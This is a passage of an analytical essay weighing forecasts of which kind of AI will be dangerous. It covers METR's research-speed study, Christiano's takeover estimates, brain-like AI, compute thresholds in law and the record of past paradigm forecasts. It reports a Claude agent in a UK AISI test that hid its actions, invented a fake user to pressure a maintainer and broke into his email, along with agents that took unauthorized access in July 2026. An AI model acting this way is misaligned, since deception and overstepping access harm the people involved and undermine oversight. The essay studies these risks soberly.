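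The mechanism is a feedback loop in which models help build better models, which then do more of the work. The models don't need bodies for this, because AI research mostly consists of writing code, running experiments on computers and judging the results.

The main evidence is a study by METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, METR found that the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If progress is *r* times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share *f* of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by

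1 + *f*(*r* − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. METR would not be surprised by any value of *r* from 1.3 to 3, and with the same share for AI, the result could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. The lower figure would be a useful boost, while the higher one would suggest that the loop is well under way.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from this and other data in several ways:

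| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

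The methods rely on much the same evidence from one or two companies, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had predicted too slow a pace. But the surprise could also mean that METR's guess is too high, and METR stressed how uncertain it was.

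Other forecasters changed their estimates less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

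Recent experience favors the forecasts of faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and most AI experts had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. This is a good reason not to dismiss short forecasts as hype, but it is weaker evidence about a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen run to completion.

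The forecast will have failed if companies do not slow down and 2027 still ends without a superhuman AI researcher. An earlier warning sign would be AI doing a growing share of Anthropic's research while test scores return to their old rate of improvement. That would mean something else, such as computing power or the time experiments take, was limiting progress.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its current pace. He puts the risk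 of an AI takeover in that year at about 10%, and considerably higher if companies take no precautions that would slow them down.

Christiano thinks that an AI trained entirely inside a data center could still be too powerful for people to compete with or control, despite its lack of real-world experience. Developers might lose control during a rapid acceleration and would then find it hard to stop, because their security is too poor to prevent rivals from stealing the system or the methods for building it.

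Christiano's evidence about motives comes from agents that learn to chase high scores. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports an example Christiano gave at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, invented a supportive user to pressure the maintainer, and broke into the maintainer's email. As in the July 2026 incident, the agent was trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power, so Christiano's forecast also depends on what much more capable systems with the same habits would do.

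A year without an AI takeover would be only weak evidence against a forecast that put the risk for that year at 10%. If a skeptic had put the risk at 0.1%, the odds between the two forecasts would shift in the skeptic's favor by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.1. Tracking how often agents break rules when they have no reason to think anyone is checking would be more informative. If more capable agents break them less often, Christiano's mechanism is weakening.

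### The forecast in laws and safety frameworks

Lawmakers have written a version of the scaling forecast into their rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws use training computation as a stand-in for abilities that are harder to measure, and neither threshold depends on whether the model controls a robot.

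Companies' own safety frameworks rely more on tests of what a model can do. The versions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 track models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automating AI research. Neither has a separate category for physical skill. Scale still plays a part in some frameworks. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, called for a full assessment once a model's "effective compute" in risky areas had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The AI Futures Project's August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also set its milestones this way.

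### Byrnes on brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most of his colleagues are preparing for the wrong system. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published on December 4, he writes that the main threat he works on has not changed since 2019. He believes human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centered on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models.

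In 2025 Byrnes argued that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple, because about 25,000 genes have to specify the brain along with the rest of the body. Yet human brains, which evolved on the savannah, later invented farming and rockets. If somebody discovers the algorithm, Byrnes expects a machine to match the brain with a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest language models of 2022. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of work, and two years at most.

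Such a system would have to build up its abilities without first imitating human text, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Whatever brought it to the human level would soon take it further. Byrnes thinks such a system would also be more dangerous, because it would pursue rewards without the human habits that language models absorb from their training text. By comparison, he considers the goal-seeking that later training adds to language models a "thin layer", a phrase listed among the topics of *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*.

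Byrnes points out that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and he expects brain-like AI to do the same. He therefore accepts that dangerous agency can arise without a body, whereas Brooks thought intelligence had to grow from one. But Byrnes rejects the claim that scaling language models is enough to produce such agency.

His estimate of the computing required is doubtful. He guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough, even for training. But the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card. A synapse may hold far less useful information than that, but nobody knows. A short genome shows that the algorithm is compact, but not that it will be easy to find or run on little computing power.

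Events have weakened Byrnes's view of language models. He wrote in 2025 that imitation naturally limited them to existing human knowledge, and that they would help AI research only about as much as good programming tools do. AI systems have since proved important theorems that no human had proved, and if METR's guess is even roughly right, they already contribute more to research than a programming tool does. Byrnes also believes a language model will never plan and found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If one did, his case against them would fail. His claim about the brain could still be true, but it would matter much less, because the danger would already have come from language models.

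### Sutton, Silver and LeCun on what should come next

Other critics of language models are trying to build their successor, and most of them do not expect it to be catastrophic. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people was reaching its limits and that agents should learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. A health assistant, for example, might track a user's sleep and heart rate for months and learn which advice improved them. Such an agent can observe the results of its actions through software, so it does not need a robot body.

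Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former student. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it. They want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses. Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company with a similar aim.

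Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, puts more weight on prediction. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the next word itself, and a video generator predicts every pixel. In JEPA, an encoder turns the present scene *x* and a later scene *y* into short descriptions, *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, and a predictor estimates the second from the first. Training reduces the difference

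| predicted *s*ᵧ − actual *s*ᵧ |

so the system can learn that a car is about to turn without also predicting how each leaf behind it will move. Developers have to prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same description, which would make the predictions perfect and useless.

In 2025 Meta trained a JEPA model on over a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. LeCun then left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. His case against language models will look weak if robots based on them keep improving faster than robots based on JEPA.

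None of this is a forecast of danger. LeCun has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover and expects developers to build guardrails into the objectives of systems that plan. Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. He and Silver acknowledged in their essay that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in. But they hoped such agents would notice when people were unhappy and adjust, and that the time physical experiments take would slow AI progress.

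Byrnes replied in 2025 that they had not solved the problem of what to reward. An agent that learns to increase a user's reported satisfaction may find that pressuring or deceiving the user works better than helping. This is a serious objection, and reward hacking in language models supports it. Byrnes and Silver roughly agree about which kind of system will be most capable, but disagree about whether anyone should want to build it.

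### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect no sudden source of danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argued that inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limits. Hospitals and banks, for example, adopt new systems slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm. In a later guide, they explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

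They accept that AI can do harm but expect ordinary defenses to deal with most of it. A model may not have enough information to distinguish a salesperson's request for an email from a fraudster's, so they would put more effort into spam filters and bank checks than into the model. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before people trusted it with important ones, and that any dangerous behavior would come to light in the process.

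That argument works for power that people hand over, but the agents in July took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation and monitoring, both ordinary security measures, would have stopped the attack. They may well be right about that attack, but it is less clear that the same measures would stop a system that was better at finding security gaps than its operators were at closing them.

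Researchers and commentators also disagree about why businesses adopt AI slowly. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the models lack abilities that most jobs require, and he calls it "cope" to blame the slow diffusion of technology. He borrows a comparison from Byrnes, who noted that skilled immigrants can join an economy without waiting decades for it to reorganize. If Patel is right, slow adoption so far is weak evidence of how quickly businesses would adopt a system that could learn a job as a person does.

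Narayanan and Kapoor now disagree less with their opponents. In a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project in late 2025, they agreed that AI with the full range of human abilities would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, though they did not expect it to. The strongest evidence against their view would be a laboratory whose AI improved itself quickly while the wider economy barely changed. METR's study is slight evidence of this, but faster progress on tests falls far short of an intelligence explosion.

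### Can language models keep learning?

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't keep learning the way a person does in the first months of a new job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

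With less than a month of 2026 left, the public evidence does not support Douglas. The difficulty is that new training can damage old knowledge. Three researchers discussed this in September in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to a Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远* (张), Charlie O'Neill described models losing general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning updates did less damage because they changed the model very little, but for the same reason they added little new knowledge. Beren Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so developers have to train a new one.

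Developers may be able to work around this. Nathan Lambert argues in the newsletter Interconnects that continual learning is a problem of building systems that give the model the right information at the right time. The three researchers also expected new versions to appear weekly, then daily and then hourly, at which point the difference from continual learning might not matter much. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes Byrnes as believing that no change to the later stages of training could turn a language model into a real continual learner. A model that worked at one company for a year and steadily improved, without losing other skills, would be good evidence against that view.

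Patel takes a position between the two camps. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that the models lack basic learning abilities, but he expects superintelligence by 2030. These views are compatible because AI research is unusually easy to automate, with plenty of tasks that a computer can check, so models with a serious weakness could help to remove it.

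### Who will invent the successor?

If language models invent the next paradigm, the first two forecasts merge. The most dangerous system might then be very different from a language model, but scaled-up language models without bodies would have produced it.

O'Neill doubted that they could. He distinguished research with a measurable goal, which AI can automate, from research whose goal nobody can specify beforehand. His example of the second kind was OpenAI's decision to train a network to predict the next word of ordinary text, at a time when Google DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. If progress requires discoveries like this and current models can't make them, the models may improve themselves only up to a limit. Byrnes also expects people to make the discovery, but it hardly matters to him who does, because he is worried about what happens afterwards.

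The wait may be short in any case. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. On this rule, the chance that the next breakthrough comes within *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer design appeared nine years ago. The chance of an equally important advance is therefore 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years.

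The rule uses no information about AI except a date, and someone has to decide which past advances count. It can't support a precise forecast, but it is a fair reply to the argument that AI must be far from dangerous because it needs a new paradigm. The essay adds that frontier laboratories already have the computing power to scale up a new method as soon as it works.

### Is computing power still a good marker?

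METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the faster progress at Anthropic, although the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Christiano's advice also concerns a source of progress other than compute. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now".

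Better algorithms also wear away a fixed threshold. Suppose that they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶/27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, in three years, and would fall below both legal lines. Thresholds can still catch the strongest models at any given time, because the leading companies spend their savings on training even better ones. They are weaker against followers, and weaker still against the system Byrnes has in mind:

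| System or rule | Training operations | Compared with the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AI, on Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 1/500 |
| EU line for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1 |
| GPT-4, by an outside estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| California's line for frontier models | 10²⁶ | 10 |

An H100, a common AI chip in 2023, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. Ten of them would complete 2 × 10²² operations in about two months. A university group could afford that, and so could many companies unknown to regulators.

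If the successor needs far more computing than Byrnes thinks, the leading laboratories will probably build it first, and regulators will at least know where to look. The European Commission can also classify a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but someone must first tell the Commission that the model exists.

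## What the cases share and how much they can prove

Lawmakers and researchers who prepare for one kind of AI rely on a forecast about a paradigm, and earlier forecasts like this have a mixed record. The table lists the main ones from the disputes over symbols, bodies, neural networks and software agents, along with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop proposal, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence".

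| Forecaster | Claim | Kind of claim | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1948 | A machine would need a body to learn languages | Necessity | Wrong |
| Dartmouth organizers, 1955 | Ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer | Timing | Wrong |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion within ten years | Timing | Thirty years too early |
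| Dreyfus, 1965 | Hand-written rules would struggle to pick out what is relevant | Difficulty | Right |
| SRI team, 1966 | Existing vision methods were adequate for Shakey | Difficulty | Wrong |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Adding layers to perceptrons would be sterile | Sufficiency, denied | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1972 | Artificial intelligence would need a body | Necessity | Wrong |
| Newell and Simon, 1975 | Intelligence requires a symbol system | Necessity | Disputed |
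| Newell and Simon, 1975 | A large enough symbol system can be intelligent | Sufficiency | Never shown |
| Brooks, 1985–91 | Sensing and movement are the hard part | Difficulty | Right |
| Brooks, 1985–91 | Higher intelligence must be built on them | Necessity | Wrong |
| Brooks, 1985–91 | Behavior-based robotics can cover all of intelligence | Sufficiency | Never shown |
| Kirsh, 1991 | Harder tasks need concepts as well as direct responses | Necessity | Right so far |
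| Etzioni's group, 1994 | Better planners would produce capable software agents | Sufficiency | Wrong about the method |
| Brooks, 2018 | The next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 | Timing | Right, but he did not foresee what it would be |

The Dartmouth proposal shows how little credentials do to guarantee an accurate forecast. Its authors included Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed an early mass-produced computer for IBM. Armstrong and colleagues argue that by any reasonable standard the proposal's forecast deserved more trust than Dreyfus's, yet Dreyfus came much closer to the truth. The organizers had often solved hard problems by starting with simple models, and they seem to have assumed that the same approach would work for language and abstraction. Nobody knew yet that ordinary English would be harder for machines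 to handle than complicated mathematics.

### Patterns and exceptions

The critics in these disputes were better at identifying their rivals' weaknesses than at judging how much their own methods could do. Brooks was right that symbolic AI had neglected sensing and movement, but he wrongly expected behavior-based robotics to handle everything else. Etzioni correctly argued that an agent did not need a robot body, but he and his colleagues expected too much of planners. Minsky and Papert proved limits of the perceptron, but the school they led later made little progress on common sense. Kirsh avoided overestimating his own methods, perhaps because he was not promoting a system of his own.

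Even the critics were reliable mainly about machines that already existed. Minsky and Papert did not expect deeper networks to overcome the perceptron's limits, and Dreyfus thought chess programs had nearly reached their own limits. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites research that helps explain this. Experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with prompt feedback, and badly on unique tasks without it. Anyone who watched the robot Shakey for an afternoon could see its faults, but it took decades to find out how far a method could go.

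The cases are weak evidence that necessity claims fail more often than claims about difficulty. Three of the four necessity claims with a clear outcome were wrong, compared with one of the three claims about difficulty. But the three wrong ones, from Turing, Dreyfus and Brooks, were much the same claim about bodies, and the success of language models refuted them all. If we count that claim once, one necessity claim was wrong and one was right. Logic alone shows that necessity claims are easy to refute, and the cases add little to that.

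Both sides of the main dispute had set aside neural networks, which eventually took the lead. Most symbolic AI researchers had given up on them by the time Brooks built his first robots, and he ignored them too. The other disputes fit this pattern less well. In the perceptron dispute, neural networks were one of the two sides, and they lost at first and won later. Robot builders combined the two rival approaches instead of turning to a third. The pattern therefore rests on one event. It may be a reason to look at approaches that both camps ignore today, but there are always many of these, and most never succeed.

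Mixed designs have often won in practice. Examples include three-layer robots, the later Roombas and the strongest chess programs. A language-model agent is also a mixed design, since an ordinary program runs the trained network. Image labeling is an exception, because trained networks replaced most of the hand-designed stages. The pattern is too easy to confirm, since almost any working product contains parts from more than one tradition.

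People also changed the meanings of their terms after the fact, as Vera and Simon did with "symbol". In a simpler case, Brooks used "flying car" in 2018 to mean a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly, but he writes that by 2026 the term had come to mean an electric helicopter without wheels. Such changes do not always help the forecaster. When Brooks loosened the meaning of "driverless", he made one of his own predictions easier to refute.

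Scores also depend heavily on who assigns them. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. About 42% of the volunteers' verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

The forecast about disembodied models could have the same problem. If developers rewarded agents for persistence and those agents caused a disaster, some people would blame scaling and others would blame the rewards. Anyone who wants to score the forecast fairly should decide beforehand whether training with such rewards counts as scaling.

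### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

In March 2019 two veteran AI researchers drew opposite conclusions from the field's history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He described a recurring cycle in which researchers build what they know into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning.

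Sutton thinks researchers repeat this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed. If the price of computing power halves every two years, the same budget buys 2⁵ = 32 times as much after ten years. A method that can use the extra power may then overtake one that cannot.

He gives four examples. Deep search won at chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play won at Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods of finding edges and other features.

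Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that the human knowledge had moved elsewhere. People still design the network, assemble its training data and write the labels. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

Brooks's best example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard kind for labeling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, by applying the same small set of weights at every position. This leaves far fewer weights to learn. A layer that turns an image of 200 × 200 pixels into a map of the same size needs 40,000² = 1.6 billion weights if it connects every pixel to every point on the map. A convolutional filter that looks at 3 × 3 pixels at a time needs only nine.

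Brooks also complained that the networks lacked knowledge that people have. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no human would do this, because people know that stop signs are red. He also objected that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, that chips were improving more slowly, and that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. His own lesson was that we should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

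The cases mostly support Sutton about the direction of change. Programs that learned from huge amounts of text took over the work that Etzioni's group had tried to do with hand-written descriptions. Brooks's argument about cost has held up poorly, since companies went on to pay for far larger training runs. His best example, convolutional networks, is also weaker now. In 2020 a team at Google showed that a transformer, which has much less knowledge of images built in, could match the best of these networks if it had enough training images.

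But computing power did not do this alone. Deeper networks were of little use until researchers had a good way to train them, and language models needed the transformer, human-written text and tasks with checkable results. Hand-built layers stayed useful in robots for decades. Sutton's essay has no example from robotics, and its examples all come from tasks with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or recognizing a word, where computing power is easiest to turn into progress.

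Both lessons are also hard to refute. Whenever a hand-built system is ahead, Sutton can answer that the long run has not arrived yet. Brooks can always point to some part of a learning system that a person designed.

Sutton and Brooks agree more than their titles suggest. Sutton advises researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space and objects, because the world is too complex for such ideas. Brooks had earlier made a similar complaint about programmers who reduced a scene to a few symbols. But his team then wrote most of its robots' behaviors by hand, which is the kind of mistake Sutton describes.

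Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* in favor of scaling language models, but Sutton has doubts about these models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they made it possible to use vast amounts of computing but depend on human knowledge, and the internet contains a limited amount of it. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that he expects systems that learn from experience to replace them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

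In the same interview, Sutton argued that language models have no real goal, because predicting the next token does not change the world. Patel objected that a model trained to solve mathematical problems seems to have the goal of getting them right. Sutton accepted that such a model has a kind of goal, but thought that mathematics was very different from learning how the physical world behaves. His description fits a model that has only learned to predict text, but not the agents of July 2026, which learned from rewards and changed the computer systems they worked on.

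Sutton's lesson therefore supports the forecast that the leading systems will use a lot of computing power, but not the forecast that they will be language models. Brooks's reply is a reminder that people still decide what to reward and what to connect a model to, and both decisions mattered in July.

### How much a handful of cases can support

These disputes are well known partly because their outcomes were surprising. Suppose the leading approach kept its lead in 17 of 20 disputes, and historians wrote only about the other three. Their readers would see a reversal in every case, although the true rate was 15%. The cases also overlap, since Minsky, Papert and Brooks all worked at MIT and the return of neural networks affected the outcome of nearly every dispute.

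Forecasts about timing provide a larger sample. Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart, and about a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed.

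The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction. The column marked 62 predictions as relying on "expert authority", so an expert who gave an argument or a model could be counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, but Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

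Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. In this table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but seem to differ. This difference does not show that any group is accurate, and the correction does not change the wide scatter of dates.

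AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same data, with 65 predictions instead of 95 after duplicates and survey results were removed. All six predictions from before 1980 were for AI sooner than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. The earliest forecasters were therefore probably too optimistic as a group.

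But a collection of public statements may exaggerate such optimism. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes one way this can happen. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The dataset included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but not Kapor's "no".

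Surveys have problems too, because their results can shift sharply within a year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The date by which the researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. The researchers may have learned a great deal in that year, or the earlier answers may have been unreliable.

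All these data concern dates, so they are only indirect evidence about whether experts can predict which paradigm will succeed. Armstrong and Sotala more usefully distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs an insight. People can predict grind fairly well. For insight, they gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 whose solution nobody could date. AI systems have since proved important theorems that no human had proved. This suggests that computing power can now supply some insights too, which would blur the distinction.

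A forecast that language models will improve with more computing power depends mostly on grind, meaning sustained routine effort. It is much harder to predict when something else will replace them, because that depends on a new insight. But as Armstrong and Sotala point out, a forecast based on grind is reliable only if its author can show that no new insight is needed.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much past reversals should affect confidence in a current forecast. The numbers here are invented. Let *H* be the forecast that the most serious AI danger of the next decade will come from scaled models without bodies. Suppose we start with an 80% chance that today's forecasters are skilled at predicting which kind of system will matter. If they are, *H* has a 90% chance of being true, and if they are not, it has a 40% chance. Then

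P(*H*) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Now we learn about the reversals. Suppose that such a record is four times as likely if forecasters lack this skill. The odds that they have it fall from 4 to 1 to even, and

P(*H*) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

The reversals lower our confidence by making us trust the forecasters less. They give us no particular reason to expect danger from robots or any other rival. If historians mostly remember surprising cases, the record is weaker evidence than a factor of four implies. With a factor of two, P(*H*) falls only to 0.73.

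Next we learn that language-model agents have broken into other companies' systems in pursuit of goals nobody gave them. Suppose the chance of seeing such incidents by now was 50% if *H* is true and 10% if it is false. Then

P(*H* given the incidents) = (0.65 × 0.5) / (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The direct evidence outweighs the history. Even if the reversals had ended all our trust in the forecasters and left the probability of *H* at 40%, the incidents would raise it to 77%.

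The 10% is the most doubtful of these numbers. Language-model agents might often break into computer systems even in a world where the worst danger came from brain-like AI, or from armies with cheap drones. The more likely that is, the less the incidents prove:

| Chance of the incidents if *H* is false | P(*H*) after the history and the incidents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 40% | 70% |
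| 50% | 65% |

In the last row, the incidents are equally likely whether the forecast is true or false, so they don't change its probability. People who disagree about the forecast should therefore argue mainly about how likely the incidents would be if it were false, which matters much more than how many paradigms have fallen in the past.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the old disputes, which were about what would work, the present one is about what will be dangerous. Danger depends partly on the access people give a system and the safeguards they put around it. A warning can therefore look mistaken because people heeded it and prevented the harm, whereas Dreyfus's forecasts about chess programs could not have made the programs any weaker.

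An approach can also do harm before a better one replaces it. If Sutton is right, something better will one day replace language models, as happened to earlier paradigms, but this further reversal would not show that language models had been safe in the meantime.

The record contains very few forecasts about danger itself. Weld and Etzioni warned in 1994 that an agent could destroy valuable things while obeying an order, and Gwern predicted in 2016 that competition would turn tools into agents. Both forecasts have held up well. Brooks's 2014 reassurance, which compared AI with a lizard, has held up less well. The reason may be that Weld and Etzioni reasoned from goals and Gwern from incentives, while Brooks reasoned from a view of how intelligence develops, but three forecasts are far too few to establish this.

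Armstrong and colleagues examined another forecast of this kind, a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that an advanced AI with almost any goal, even winning at chess, would try to improve itself, protect itself and gain resources. They separated a weak claim, that an AI could come to behave this way, from a strong claim, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain but thought the strong one needed further assumptions, since many people, for example, do not seek power or self-improvement. The July agents support the weak claim only in part, because they sought passwords and control of computers that nobody had given them but showed little interest in their own survival.

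The most important difference is that today's systems already act. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala complained that there was almost no empirical evidence about AI predictions, because the predictions were about a machine nobody had built. Researchers can now watch agents at work, change their training or safeguards, and run the same test again. This gives forecasters the feedback that experts need to improve. So far, though, that feedback comes from incidents that people could stop, and it may be a poor guide to systems that people cannot stop.
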